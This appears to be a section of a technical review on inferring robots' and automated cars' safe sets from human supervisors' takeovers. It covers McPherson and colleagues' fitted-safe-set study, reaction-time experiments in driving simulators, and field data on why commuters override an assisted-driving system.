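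An experimenter can tell these two people apart by using glancing approaches. If the robot is on course to pass half a unit to one side of the centre, the first supervisor takes over 2.2 units before it draws level with the centre, and the second 2.4 units before. That difference is only 0.07 seconds of driving, so the experimenter would need many takeovers to see it. If the robot would only graze the obstacle, the first supervisor never takes over, while the second takes over at 1.4 units.

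The study models the noise with a normal distribution, although researchers often describe imperfect human choices with a Boltzmann distribution, in which the probability of an option rises exponentially with its value. *Approaches to Safety in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee, 2020), a dissertation that retells the study, explains why a Boltzmann distribution would fail here. Safety values are highest far from the obstacle, so a Boltzmann supervisor would be most likely to take over as early and as far away as possible, whereas the normal distribution peaks at the margin.

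### Fitting the model to takeovers

Given a candidate value function $\hat V$ and $p$ takeovers at states $x_1, \dots, x_p$, the maximum-likelihood estimates are simply the mean and variance of the values at takeover:

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{j=1}^{p} \hat V(x_j), \qquad \hat\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{j=1}^{p} \left(\hat V(x_j) - \hat\mu\right)^2.$$

The remaining step is to choose $\hat V$, which represents the supervisor's mental picture. Each candidate requires a separate reachability computation, and there may be no usable formula for how the likelihood changes between candidates. McPherson and colleagues therefore computed a library of value functions in advance, for maximum turning rates between 0 and 3 radians per second, and picked the one with the highest likelihood. Substituting the estimates above reduces this likelihood to $(2\pi e\,\hat\sigma^2)^{-p/2}$, so the search selects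 the turning rate for which the safety values at takeover vary least.

This rule has a bias that the study does not discuss. It compares densities of safety values rather than positions, and the value changes less with distance for a robot that turns slowly. In the head-on example, takeovers that scatter by half a unit around a distance of 3 units have values that scatter by 0.35 if the turning radius is 3, but by 0.30 if it is 4. With 40 takeovers, the search would favour the slower-turning robot by about 700 to 1, although head-on takeovers give almost no evidence of which robot the supervisor has in mind. Multiplying each density by the rate at which the value changes along the robot's path would remove this bias. Without that correction, supervisors may seem to underestimate the robot's agility more than they do. The size of the effect on the published fits depends on the mix of head-on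 and glancing approaches.

McPherson and colleagues also wanted the learned set to be conservative, meaning it should lie inside the true safe set. They proposed a prior with two parts. The first gives zero probability to any candidate whose unsafe region fails to cover the true unsafe region, on the assumption that supervisors do not overestimate the robot's agility. The second rules out negative margins, so a negative $\hat\mu$ becomes zero. Together they guarantee that the fitted boundary lies at or before the true edge, even if a supervisor took over too late every time. An engineer needs to know the true edge to apply the first part, so the method can't supply that edge where nobody has a good model of the robot.

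### The experiment

Participants first drove a simulated robot from the keyboard for one minute to get a feel for how it turned. In the second phase, they watched a robot drive toward an obstacle and decided when to step in. The experimenters used these takeovers to fit the safe sets. *Towards Mutual Understanding between Mortals and Machines in Motion for Safety* (McPherson, 2022), another dissertation that covers the study, compares the second phase to a game of chicken in which the experimenters recorded where each person flinched and steered the robot away.

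The third phase tested the result. Teams of robots travelled back and forth across a screen with ten obstacles on it. Each robot had an 80% chance of detecting an obstacle, and if it did, it turned at the boundary of its team's safe set. If it didn't, it would crash unless the supervisor removed the obstacle with a mouse click. A removal lost the supervisor half as many points as a crash, and a new obstacle appeared elsewhere each time. To maximize their score, supervisors should therefore click only if the chance that the robot has missed the obstacle is more than 50%. That chance is 20% at the start of an approach, so the supervisor has to wait to see whether the robot turns.

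Each participant supervised three kinds of robot team. The standard robots turned at the true edge. The conservative robots used the true dynamics but treated every obstacle as twice its real size. The learned robots turned at the estimated margin $\hat\mu$ of that participant's fitted safe set.

McPherson and colleagues prove that the last arrangement would eliminate unneeded takeovers if supervisors had no noise and the fit were perfect. A robot that had detected the obstacle would always turn at the supervisor's boundary, so any robot that crossed it must have missed the obstacle. Real supervisors are noisy, and about half of their takeovers come before the average margin, so the model predicts that some unneeded takeovers will remain.

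It also predicts the number of unneeded takeovers. If a takeover from the second phase lies inside a team's safe set, the supervisor acted before that team's robots would have turned. The same nervousness in the third phase would therefore cause an unneeded takeover. The table compares the predictions with the results.

| Team's safe set | Second-phase takeovers inside it, of 440 | Predicted unneeded takeovers, relative to standard | Unneeded takeovers per trial | Observed, relative to standard |
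|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 397 | 100% | 12.54 | 100% |
| Learned | 220 | 55.4% | 7.31 | 58.3% |
| Conservative | 115 | 29% | 4.68 | 37.3% |

Both the learned and the conservative robots caused significantly fewer unneeded takeovers than the standard ones (p = 0.033 and p < 0.01). The learned and conservative robots did not differ significantly from each other. In questionnaires, participants did not report significantly more trust in the learned robots than in the standard ones (p = 0.21).

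For nine of the 11 people in the analysis, the learned robots took shorter detours than the conservative ones. McPherson and colleagues expected participants to prefer the learned robots for this, but the answers showed no preference (p = 0.8). The researchers suspect that people cared more about being able to tell what a robot was doing than about the length of its path.

### How much the fitting contributed

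The drop from 12.54 to 7.31 is good evidence that takeovers in one task help predict nervousness in another. The tasks were quite different. Participants steered one robot away from danger in the first and clicked on obstacles among a crowd of robots in the second.

The case for fitting a set to each person is weaker. Doubling the size of the obstacles required no data about anyone, and on average it led to fewer unneeded takeovers than the learned sets. The difference was not significant, but with 11 people, either method could still have a sizeable advantage. McPherson and colleagues did not test participants with a set fitted to somebody else. That test would have shown whether the personal fit mattered or whether any earlier turn would have worked as well.

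The close agreement between 55.4% and 58.3% is also weak evidence for the fit. The predicted figure of 220 is half of 440, as it would be for any set whose boundary sits at the mean value of the takeovers, so the prediction would have been the same if the search had picked the wrong turning rate. The conservative set provides a better test because its boundary did not depend on the takeovers. For that set, the model predicted about 3.6 unneeded takeovers per trial, and participants made 4.68, or 29% more. Some of the excess may come from repeated judgement, since a robot that skirts an obstacle gives the supervisor many chances to become alarmed.

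McPherson and colleagues also counted completed trips and collisions during the third phase, but they report no results for either. The collision counts would have been particularly useful because the number of unneeded takeovers can't distinguish between two possible effects of early turns. When a robot turns early, the supervisor learns sooner that it has detected the obstacle, which should make robots that have missed one easier to spot. But a supervisor who has learned to expect early turns might also relax and click too late.

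### Late supervisors and the true edge

In 43 of the 440 takeovers in the second phase, the robot was already outside the true safe set, where no steering could have saved it. If the true safety values at takeover followed a single normal distribution, that share would mean the average takeover happened 1.3 standard deviations inside the set's edge. This is one of the few direct measurements of where takeovers fall relative to a known edge, but the selection of participants probably makes it too favourable.

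In the experiment, McPherson and colleagues enforced conservativeness by excluding participants whose learned sets were not conservative, rather than by applying the prior on turning rates. (Read literally, their wording would exclude the cautious participants instead, but the stated purpose makes the meaning clear.) The rule excludes people who take over close to the obstacle, either because they react slowly or because they think the robot can turn more tightly than it can. They don't report how many people the rule removed. They list 12 participants and analyse 11, so it may have been only one, in which case the 440 takeovers would be 40 for each person who remained. Removing one late supervisor in 12 matters little for studying unneeded takeovers, but a great deal for estimating how often supervisors act too late.

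The model has no separate term for reaction latency either. McPherson and colleagues attribute the noise to observation errors or variation in reaction time and treat both as symmetric around the margin, so the average latency makes the estimated margin smaller. Suppose a supervisor with a correct picture of the robot decides to act 4.2 units from the centre of the obstacle in the example above. If the response takes 0.4 seconds, the robot covers another 1.2 units and the takeover comes at 3 units. The supervisor wanted a margin of 1.16, but the fit returns 0.24. Because all the robots drove at the same speed, the missing part of the margin does not show up in the data, as in the braking example.

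Robots that use the learned set would therefore turn 3 units from the obstacle, just as the supervisor takes over. To prevent the takeover, they have to turn at 4.2 units or earlier, before the supervisor decides to intervene.

To deal with the noise, McPherson and colleagues propose having the robots turn at a higher value than $\mu$. They calculate that robots turning at $\mu + 2\sigma$ would avoid more than 97% of the states where the takeovers used for learning occurred. Whether this also makes up for latency depends on how consistent the supervisor is. If the values at takeover have a standard deviation of 0.5, the robot in the example turns at 4.3 units, which is early enough. If the supervisor is just as slow but more consistent, with a standard deviation of 0.1, the robot turns at 3.3 units. The supervisor decided to take over 0.3 seconds before that point, and will do so unless seeing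 the robot turn stops them in time. The added margin is proportional to the total scatter in the takeover values, whatever its cause, and a constant delay adds no scatter.

The method can serve its purpose without separating these causes perfectly, because turning a little too early only lengthens the robot's path. But the fitted turning rate, like the braking strength in the earlier example, reflects what the supervisor believes about the machine and can't replace a measurement of it. One participant's takeovers fitted best with a rate of 0.75, although the robots could turn at 1.

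### Differences between individuals

Of the 11 fitted sets, three resembled the standard set, which means these participants let the robot come close to its real limit. Another three resembled the conservative set. The remaining five had a distinct shape, which McPherson and colleagues interpret as a preference for gradual turns that begin well before the obstacle.

These groups help explain why the learned robots did not stand out. When a participant's fitted set resembled either the standard or the conservative one, two of the teams they saw behaved almost alike. This happened for six of the 11 participants, so one of their comparisons could reveal little difference. McPherson and colleagues acknowledge this for the conservative set, and suggest that a later experiment should use a baseline clearly more cautious than the participants themselves.

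McPherson concludes from the variation among the sets that designers should fit a system closely to each supervisor. The study gives some reason to try this, but it doesn't show how stable the differences are. Each participant went through the second phase only once, so a person whose set looked cautious may have been cautious only that day. Some of the variation must also come from fitting two or three numbers to a few dozen noisy takeovers, and the study gives no margins of error for the individual sets. Fitting each person's set twice, from separate sessions, would show how much of the variation comes from lasting differences between people.

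### What became of the idea

Few later studies have built directly on the fitted sets, although other groups have modelled the decision to take over in different ways. The two lead researchers presented the study again in their dissertations, using the same data, and both then described limitations that led them to other work.

Scobee points out that a learned safe set is hard to update once robots use it. People may become comfortable with closer approaches as they get used to a robot. But a robot that always turns at the old boundary comes closer only when it has failed to detect an obstacle, so people's takeovers can't reveal that the boundary has moved. Scobee also notes that takeovers provide information only when the supervisor thinks things are already going badly.

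Scobee therefore turned to learning constraints from successful behaviour. In one test, 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle on the floor, and an algorithm looked for places that they avoided more than their goal alone would explain. It found the obstacle, but it also marked three free patches of floor as forbidden. Those false constraints matched the volunteers' paths better than the real obstacle did, apparently because people favoured one side for a reason the algorithm did not model. It is therefore hard to separate what people prefer from what is dangerous using demonstrations, just as it is using takeovers.

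McPherson was more concerned with the supervisor's experience. A robot that turns exactly at the boundary of someone's comfort reassures them only at the last moment. In the later chapters of the dissertation, McPherson therefore designs movements that reveal a robot's intentions early. The robot chooses a path that makes sense only if it has noticed the person in its way.

Shih (2019), working outside the original group, used the same mathematics in *Predicting Stochastic Human Forward Reachable Sets Based on Learned Human Behavior* to predict how a person steers a vehicle around a moving robot. Shih notes that a supervisor's safe set models when someone will step in but not which way they will go, and that it covers only static obstacles. Shih's method instead gives a learning algorithm safety values as inputs, alongside positions and angles. In an experiment with eight participants, the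 algorithm predicted people's steering better with the safety values than without them.

The direction of a person's response can also help locate a boundary. *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback* (2024) describes a method for learning safety constraints in which the user makes directional corrections to the robot's motion while the robot is running. The robot updates its constraints immediately and keeps running, so the user can see the effect of each correction and respond to it.

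## Experiments on human reaction time, comfort and anticipation

The margins McPherson and colleagues fitted include a reaction delay of unknown length. Other researchers have timed such delays directly, mostly in driving simulators, where the experimenter can choose when trouble begins.

### Takeovers after an alarm

In the usual experiment, an automated car meets something it can't handle and sounds an alarm, called a takeover request. Takeover time is measured from the alarm until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies, most of them of this kind, with 4,556 participants. The mean of the 520 average takeover times, one for each experimental condition, was 2.72 seconds. A car at 20 metres per second travels 54 metres in that time.

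Average takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, far too widely for differences in reflexes to explain. Drivers took 0.87 seconds in an experiment where they had to brake for a bright red stop sign, and almost 20 seconds in one that gave them a 60-second countdown. Zhang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing the ability to take over quickly from the motivation to do so. Drivers with time to spare use it to check the mirrors and settle into the seat. A measured takeover time therefore includes some waiting that the driver chose, which would count in the measurement model as a smaller margin rather than a longer latency.

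To see what changes takeover time, Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of conditions within the same study.

| Change in conditions | Average change in takeover time (s) |
|---|---|
| Long time budget instead of a short one | +1.35 |
| Holding a phone or other device | +1.33 |
| Watching or reading something hands-free | +0.29 |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 |
| Takeover request instead of none | −0.58 |
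| Request that the driver could see coming | −0.54 |

The last row is based on five studies or fewer. Practice may skew the overall mean, because 92 of the 129 studies tested the same people in several conditions. A supervisor facing the first real failure in months is probably more like a first-time participant than a practised one.

Average takeover times also don't show the slow responses that cause most of the danger. Takeover times have a long right tail, and they vary more in conditions that slow people down. The correlation between the mean and the standard deviation was 0.82. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, lists results from one experiment in which young drivers with no other task took an average of 2.58 seconds in light traffic, with a standard deviation of 0.97. If those times followed a log-normal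 distribution, one driver in twenty would need more than 4.4 seconds and one in a hundred more than 5.6. The real tail may be longer, because studies usually exclude people who never respond from the average.

Takeover time also depends on which control the driver has to use. Karimi, Barbin and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative safety analysis of take-over control mechanisms of conditionally automated vehicles*, had 30 people ride in a simulated car at 110 kilometres per hour. On the last run, two crashed vehicles came into view round a curve and the car asked the driver to take over with five seconds to spare. Ten people could take over only with the pedals, ten only with the steering wheel and ten only with a button. On average, they took 1.04, 2.00 and 2.49 seconds respectively. At that speed, the car travels 44 metres in the extra time the button took compared with the pedals.

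Karimi and colleagues analysed the takeover times with survival functions, which give the share of drivers who have not yet taken over at each moment. According to their fitted coefficients, 11% of drivers with pedals would still not have taken over after 1.5 seconds, compared with 66% of those with the wheel and 87% of those with the button. One person with the button took 6.64 seconds, which raised that group's average from about 2.0 seconds to 2.5. Three of the four collisions happened in the button group. This is relevant to robots because many of them can be taken over only with a stop button.

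### Noticing a fault without an alarm

With an alarm, a driver doesn't have to judge whether or when to act. The supervisors who produce takeover logs usually have no alarm and must judge from the machine's movements whether something is wrong. Only 34 of the 520 averages collected by Zhang and colleagues came from conditions without a takeover request. Those averages were slightly shorter than the rest (2.40 seconds against 2.75), even though requests speed people up within a study. This is probably because drivers without a request were more often supposed to be watching the road.

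The driver's attitude may also depend on who starts the transition. In a simulator study with 16 participants, Maggi, Romano and Carsten (2022, *Transitions Between Highly Automated and Longitudinally Assisted Driving*) found that people were more engaged with the driving when they had started the transition themselves.

Without an alarm, it is also unclear when to start measuring reaction time. An experimenter can measure from when the fault begins, but a slow fault may be invisible for the first few seconds. In the measurement model, latency starts at the state that prompts the takeover, and only the supervisor could say when that state occurred.

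*Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* (Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues, 2020) varied the severity of a steering fault. Nineteen participants, after one exclusion, supervised a simulated car that drove round a bend at 8 metres per second. On each trial the steering developed a constant error without warning. If nobody acted, the car would leave the road after a time $F$, from 2.2 seconds for the worst faults to 19.5 seconds for the mildest. Participants kept their hands loosely on the wheel and took over by pulling a paddle behind it.

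The researchers recorded how much time was left before the car would have left the road. On average it was

$$\text{time left} = 0.33 + 0.36\,F \text{ seconds}.$$

For the worst fault, this gives a reaction after 1.1 seconds, with 1.1 seconds left before the car leaves the road. For a fault that would take 9.55 seconds to put the car off the road, the reaction comes after 5.8 seconds, with 3.8 left.

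The measured slope of 0.36 rules out two simple models of takeover. If people reacted a fixed time after the fault, every extra second of $F$ would add a second to the time left, and the slope would be 1. If they acted a fixed time before leaving the road, the slope would be 0. Acting at a fixed distance from the road edge would also give a slope between 0 and 1, since a slowly drifting car takes longer to cover any given distance. But any delay in pulling the paddle would then make the constant term negative, and the measured constant is positive. Mole and colleagues suggest that accumulation of evidence could explain the pattern, since a small error seen for a long time would then count as much as a large one seen briefly.

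Subtracting a fixed one second from every takeover time in this experiment would give an estimate of when the fault began that is about right for the sharpest faults but several seconds too late for the mild ones.

Mole and colleagues also attributed about 61% of the predicted spread to the same driver reacting differently to the same fault, and 35% to differences between drivers. The noise term in the measurement model was therefore larger than the personal term, so a few takeovers are weak evidence of what kind of supervisor someone is. The split is only approximate because the study had 19 participants, aged 20 to 32.

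In half of the trials, participants also listened for target letters in a stream of spoken ones. This reduced the time left by only 0.1 seconds and increased its spread by about 10%, but even shifts this small can matter near the edge. The researchers estimated from their fitted model that drivers would fail to stay on the road in 1.3% of faults with $F = 2$, or 4.4% if they were also listening for letters. They then added one second of delay to allow for surprise, based on the practice effect in the meta-analysis. With this delay, more than three quarters of the failures ended outside the lane in their two examples, in which a car goes straight on at a bend on a rural road or a motorway.

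### Whether comfort is a time, a distance or a visual cue

Comparing takeovers at different speeds can distinguish latency from a margin measured in metres, but not from one measured in seconds. Car-following experiments mostly support a margin in seconds.

*The exact determination of subjective risk and comfort thresholds in car following* reports tests at 50, 100 and 150 kilometres per hour to find the time headway (the gap to the car ahead divided by one's own speed) at which people began to feel at risk or uncomfortable. Preferred headways varied from person to person, but each person's thresholds did not differ significantly between the three speeds. It also made no difference whether people kept the distance themselves or let an assistance system do it.

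Evidence from real roads roughly agrees. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Field Study on Adaptive Cruise Control* (2023) used nine speeds from 25 to 65 miles per hour and found that nearly 80% of drivers were consistently comfortable with the gap the cruise control kept. Comfort dipped slightly at around 45 miles per hour.

Headway is a convenient measure because it relates directly to the true edge of the safe set. If two cars travel at the same speed with equally good brakes, an ideal controller that brakes at the same instant as the car ahead needs no gap, so the whole headway is margin, and a constant headway gives a constant margin in seconds.

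Steady following is calm, however, and most safety takeovers happen when a gap is closing. Drivers then seem to respond to *looming*, the growth of an object's image on the retina. Dividing the angle that the car ahead fills by the rate at which this angle grows gives an estimate of the time to collision without the driver needing to know distance or speed. In field experiments, Wada, Takahashi and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of Time-Gap Settings of Adaptive Cruise Control (ACC)*, measured how much risk drivers felt when a car ahead slowed down, and modelled the feeling with the inverse of the time to collision.

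In one published model, drivers respond 1.5 seconds after the time to collision falls to 4 seconds. A driver approaching the stalled truck would therefore take over 2.5 seconds from it, at distances of 25, 50 and 75 metres for speeds of 10, 20 and 30 metres per second. These distances are offset from the true edge by about 19, 25 and 19 metres, and the offset falls to zero at 40 metres per second. Takeover distance is proportional to speed, with no $v^2$ term, so an engineer who estimated braking strength from that term would conclude that the brakes were infinitely strong. A threshold of 3.5 seconds with a latency of 1 second would produce the same takeovers.

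Siebert, Oehl and Pfister tested whether ratings of risk, difficulty, effort and comfort change steadily with headway or only past a threshold, as an earlier study had found. A takeover model with a sharp comfort edge assumes such a threshold. If discomfort grows steadily, the edge is the point at which a particular person decides to act, and that point can move with motive, as it did for the test-track drivers of Bärgman and colleagues, who accepted smaller gaps when they imagined being late.

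Personal differences in comfort appear to last. *Long-term One-year Stability of Discomfort Perception in Automated Driving* reports that discomfort was fairly stable when 28 people aged 20 to 72 were retested after a year. This gives some support to fitting a safe set to each supervisor, although feeling discomfort is not the same as taking over.

### When people expect the machine to fail

Bianchi Piccinini, Lehtonen and colleagues came close to isolating anticipation in *How do drivers respond to silent automation failures* by changing what drivers expected in otherwise similar situations. In a moving simulator, 49 drivers followed a white van at 100 kilometres per hour, first with plain cruise control, which only holds a speed, and then with adaptive cruise control, which also brakes for the car ahead. The van braked six times in each drive. In the second drive, the adaptive system neither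 braked nor warned the driver the third and sixth times.

Drivers braked significantly later when they expected the adaptive system to brake than when they knew they had to brake themselves. They also reacted faster to the adaptive system's second failure than to its first. With plain cruise control they did not improve between the same two events, so general practice does not explain the improvement well. Drivers had apparently learned from the first failure to expect another. The comparison between the two systems is less reliable, because everybody drove with plain cruise control first and could have been more tired or less alert when they drove with the adaptive system.

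The researchers tested two explanations for the delay. In one, drivers predict how the van's image would grow if the system were braking properly, and accumulate only the difference between that prediction and what they see. In the other, watching automation makes people less alert, so they accumulate the same evidence more slowly. The second model fitted the spread of braking times somewhat better, but it had an extra parameter and predicted an interaction that the data did not clearly show. The drivers' accounts support the first explanation. When asked what had alerted them, 27 of the 49 mentioned that the car had not braked as they expected, while 12 mentioned the shrinking distance. Nine had not noticed any failure.

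If the first explanation is right, the comfort edge depends on how the machine usually behaves as well as on the state. People would take over differently from two robots at the same distance from the same obstacle if one robot usually turned earlier. An engineer who updated the controller would then have to collect new takeover data, even if the robot's dynamics had not changed.

This specific kind of expectation seems to matter more than general trust. An earlier simulator study, *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control* (Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues), found a strong correlation between what regular users believed the system would do in a critical situation and the safety margins they kept. Their trust in the system had no influence on their behaviour. Similarly, in McPherson and colleagues' work with robot teams, the learned boundaries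 reduced unneeded takeovers without significantly raising reported trust. Trust and comfort can also diverge. *From Manual to Automated Driving* (Saljoqi, Orsini and colleagues, 2025) reports that people trusted automated vehicles more after using adaptive cruise control, but felt less safe if its headway did not match their preference.

A single bad experience may also affect drivers less than one would expect. In an experiment by DEKRA (2024), a German vehicle inspection company, and TU Dresden, some drivers received a false alarm and others received a takeover request with an understandable cause. Later the car drifted toward the oncoming lane without alerting them. Eye tracking showed no major difference between the effects of the two kinds of request. However, these drivers were reading or answering e-mails, which the simulated level of automation allowed, so they were not supervisors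 in the sense used here.

Reaction-time experiments tend to discard the clearest examples of anticipation. Mole and colleagues removed the 2.5% of trials in which participants took over before the fault began, and Karimi and colleagues lost five of 90 planned measurements because drivers acted before the request. Excluding these takeovers is reasonable because they have no reaction time. But they look the same as other takeovers in a field log, and an engineer who subtracts a standard latency would move them even farther from the danger.

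### Professional driving assessors

*How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed* (Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of eight assessors from the Dutch licensing authority, whose job includes training new driving examiners. Each sat in the back of a car at a dummy steering wheel, with a live view of the road on a screen. They supervised what appeared to be an automated system in real traffic jams, but a hidden professional driver was driving. They could take over at any time by pressing two buttons, and they spoke their thoughts aloud.

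The assessors received 88 takeover requests and took over 43 more times without one, about once every 13 or 14 minutes of the test. Many of these takeovers had little to do with danger. The assessors said the car was too slow or left gaps that would annoy other drivers, or that they wanted to change lanes early to keep traffic moving. A professional told to put safety first was at the real controls, so few if any of the 43 takeovers could have happened near the true boundary of the safe set.

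The assessors also kept checking their mirrors when the system allowed them to look away. One said this let them act if the system did not, and another called it an occupational habit. Their expertise seems to have made them watch more closely without making them more tolerant. But the experiment had no comparison group of ordinary drivers, and thinking aloud for an hour probably keeps anyone attentive. The number of takeovers also depended on who ran the session, because some experimenters created more awkward situations than others.

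### Plausible values, and how far they carry over

These experiments support a latency of about 1 second for a supervisor who is watching, has a foot near the brake and sees an obvious hazard, so the 0.8 seconds in the braking example is near the fast end. For less obvious faults, unfamiliar controls or a first failure, 2 to 3 seconds is more realistic, and the slowest people take 5 seconds or more. If the supervisor in the example wants a margin of 20 metres at 20 metres per second, a latency of 1 second puts the takeover exactly on the true edge, and a latency of 2.5 seconds puts it 30 metres beyond. The 30-metre figure is pessimistic, since people respond faster when they see that time is short.

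Margins are harder to measure because most experiments record only the part left after the delay. In the steering experiment, drivers took over 1.1 to 3.8 seconds before the car would have left the road, for faults with $F$ between 2.2 and 9.55 seconds. Mole and colleagues took half a second before leaving the road as the last point at which a driver could still stay on it, so these takeovers came roughly 0.6 to 3.3 seconds before the human edge. The median gaps that Bärgman and colleagues found on the test track fall in the same range, although they come from a different manoeuvre.

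Differences between simulator conditions probably carry over to roads better than the absolute times do. Only five of the 129 studies in the meta-analysis used a real car, and Zhang and colleagues note that people who feel no physical risk may not hurry. Liang and colleagues calculated an average takeover time of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers, less than half the average in the meta-analysis. Part of the gap must come from who was driving and what else they were doing, because test drivers are paid to watch the road. But simulator participants expect something to happen within the hour, so Mole and colleagues regard their own estimates of failure as a best case.

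There is less evidence on reaction times for robots. A person beside a robot arm lacks the years of practice that drivers have at braking, may have to reach for a stop button, and sees movements that do not loom as an approaching car does. Latency should still depend on the control, the severity of the fault and what the person expects, but the values in seconds may differ. An engineer could measure them by introducing harmless faults at known times, provided the faults are rare enough that the supervisor is not waiting for them.

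## Field records of why drivers take over and whether they needed to

In experiments on reaction time, the researchers create the hazard, so nearly every takeover is a response to danger. On ordinary roads, drivers take over for many other reasons, and the reason is rarely clear from the car's data. Researchers have tried to identify the reasons by asking drivers or by studying how the car moved afterwards. They have to work out what the car would have done without the takeover to find out whether it was needed.

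### Commuters who explained their own takeovers

For *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving*, Schwager, Grimm and colleagues (2024) lent test cars to Porsche employees for a week of commuting and obtained usable data from 17 of them. The cars had a production assistance system that controls speed but not steering. It keeps to the speed limit, slows for curves and roundabouts, and follows the car ahead. It does not respond to traffic lights or crossing traffic, so the driver has to. After each correction, drivers recorded a voice note saying which control they used, where, why, and what they had wanted the car to do. Over 4,334 kilometres, they corrected the system about once every 1.7 minutes.

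Averaged over drivers, 53.7% of the corrections reflected personal preference in situations the system was designed to handle. Another 27.7% came in traffic situations beyond its design, and 12.3% made up for wrong map or sensor information. The rest were unintentional or unexplained, or did not fit a category.

Many of these corrections were not takeovers in the sense used here, because the driver only changed the set speed with a lever and the system stayed in control. Schwager's (2026) doctoral thesis from Karlsruhe, *Optimization and Personalization of Assisted Driving Functions based on Implicit Driver Feedback*, recounts the same data and lists the controls drivers used for each kind of reason. We can use that list to work out the figures for takeovers alone, meaning corrections with a pedal or the cancel function.

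| Reason | All corrections | Takeovers only |
|---|---|---|
| Personal preference | 1,917 (57%) | 1,103 (45%) |
| Situation beyond the system's design | 798 (24%) | 798 (33%) |
| Wrong map or sensor information | 401 (12%) | 350 (14%) |
| Unintentional, unexplained or other | 231 (7%) | 187 (8%) |
| Total | 3,347 | 2,438 |

Preference is still the largest category, but it no longer makes up the majority. (These are raw counts, so people with long commutes weigh more than in the averages above.)

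In 1,457 of the 2,438 takeovers, or 60%, the driver pressed the accelerator. Schwager summarises an older field test of adaptive cruise control in which that share was about 80% at speeds between 70 and 130 kilometres per hour. An engineer who treated every takeover as a point on the boundary of the safe set would mark many places as dangerous where the driver only found the car too slow. Keeping only the 915 takeovers in which the driver braked would remove most of this error, though 144 of those were also matters of preference.

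The drivers' notes had no category for danger, so they don't directly show what share of takeovers concerned safety. A rough upper limit is the 29% of takeovers, about 695, in which drivers braked because the system would not handle the traffic or had wrong information. Drivers may also have pressed the accelerator for safety in a few cases, such as when the car slowed for a vehicle that was not in its way. But most of the 695 must have been routine, since giving way and stopping at red lights made up more than 70% of the traffic interactions in the first count.

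These routine stops are needed takeovers that happen far from the true edge of the safe set. The system would have driven through the red light, and the driver knew that from the start. Suppose a commuter travelling at 14 metres per second (about 50 kilometres per hour) brakes gently, at 2 metres per second squared. They have to start braking 49 metres from the line, but a car that can brake at 8 metres per second squared could stop in 12 metres. A boundary drawn where the driver took over would therefore be 37 metres too cautious.

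The study offers little evidence about following distance, the margin that most comfort experiments measure. Only about 1.5% of corrections adjusted how the car followed another. Drivers could choose the gap in the system's settings, and the researchers did not count changes to that setting. The takeover log therefore largely leaves out a comfort margin that people can set in advance.

Drivers also put up with behaviour they disliked. One with a long commute grew tired of correcting the car and accepted what it did, and another felt that corrections were futile because the car would do the same thing again. Participants made fewer preference corrections on their first drive than on later ones (p = 0.020). Schwager attributes this to learning, but the analysis tested eight drives separately, so one such result could be due to chance. But 13 of the 17 participants said they were satisfied with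 the system where they had not intervened, so for most of them, not taking over was a fair sign of comfort.

People who corrected the system more often were less satisfied with it overall (a rank correlation of −0.60). The correlation was weaker (−0.32) and not significant for corrections in situations the system wasn't designed to handle. Schwager and colleagues suggest that drivers forgive a system for failing in these situations. With 17 people, the difference between the two correlations could easily be due to chance.

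### The same driver at different places

The commuters drove the same route many times, so Schwager could check whether they behaved the same way on each pass. The analysis covered preference corrections at six types of location, including curves, roundabouts and speed limit changes. It excluded passes on which a slower car ahead would have influenced the driver.

Few drivers followed a general rule. Four of the 17 corrected the system's speed in the same direction on at least 90% of their passes through roundabouts, and no driver was that consistent at any other type of place. One driver intervened at only one of the spots where the speed limit rose, but did so there every time.

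Drivers were much more regular at particular places. The data included 1,185 combinations of a driver and a place with at least three usable passes. The driver intervened on at least two thirds of the passes in 29% of these combinations and on a quarter or fewer in 59%, with only 12% in between. The places with regular interventions accounted for 84% of the 1,500 preference corrections in this part of the data.

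With so few passes per place, some of this regularity could arise by chance. Drivers intervened on roughly 30% of passes overall. If each pass were an independent draw with that probability, more than a third of the combinations would fall in between, three times the share Schwager found. Some of the difference reflects people who intervene almost everywhere or almost nowhere, but the contrast within individual drivers suggests that places matter too.

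A model that contains only distance, speed and curvature treats two similar curves as the same state. If a driver always speeds up in one and never in the other, the difference is counted as noise. Some of the scatter in takeovers that the measurement model assigns to $\varepsilon$ may therefore come from things the driver can see and the model omits, such as how far ahead the road is visible. The evidence concerns preferred speed, though, and nobody has shown that takeovers for safety are equally regular.

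Schwager concluded that the car's speed should be adjusted for each driver at each place. Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues (2026) used a simulator to test an algorithm that does this in *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*.

### Sorting takeovers without asking the driver

Voice notes are impractical for a large fleet, so Schwager trained classifiers to infer the reason for a takeover from the car's signals and map data. The main task was to separate voluntary adjustments from takeovers that the system's limits or errors made necessary.

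The best classifier reached an F1-score of 92.1%. This score combines the share of its labels that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. A crude rule that labels every accelerator press voluntary and every brake press necessary reached 75.1%. The classifier did best when Schwager trained it on 29 detailed reasons and merged them into two groups afterwards.

The classifier's errors fall mostly on braking, where an engineer looking for a safety boundary most needs to know whether a takeover was necessary. It put more than 90% of cases in the right group for the eight kinds of voluntary adjustment made with the accelerator, but between 50% and 75% for the five kinds made with the brake. It mislabeled about 39% of the 161 braking cases as necessary takeovers. For example, when drivers slowed before a turn because they preferred a lower speed, it often labeled this as giving way to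 traffic.

Schwager traces this to missing data. The recordings covered the car ahead but included almost nothing about crossing traffic. Without that information, a driver slowing for an approaching car looks almost the same in the recordings as a driver slowing from habit. Cameras and radar could supply some of the missing context.

### Autopilot and Super Cruise on American roads

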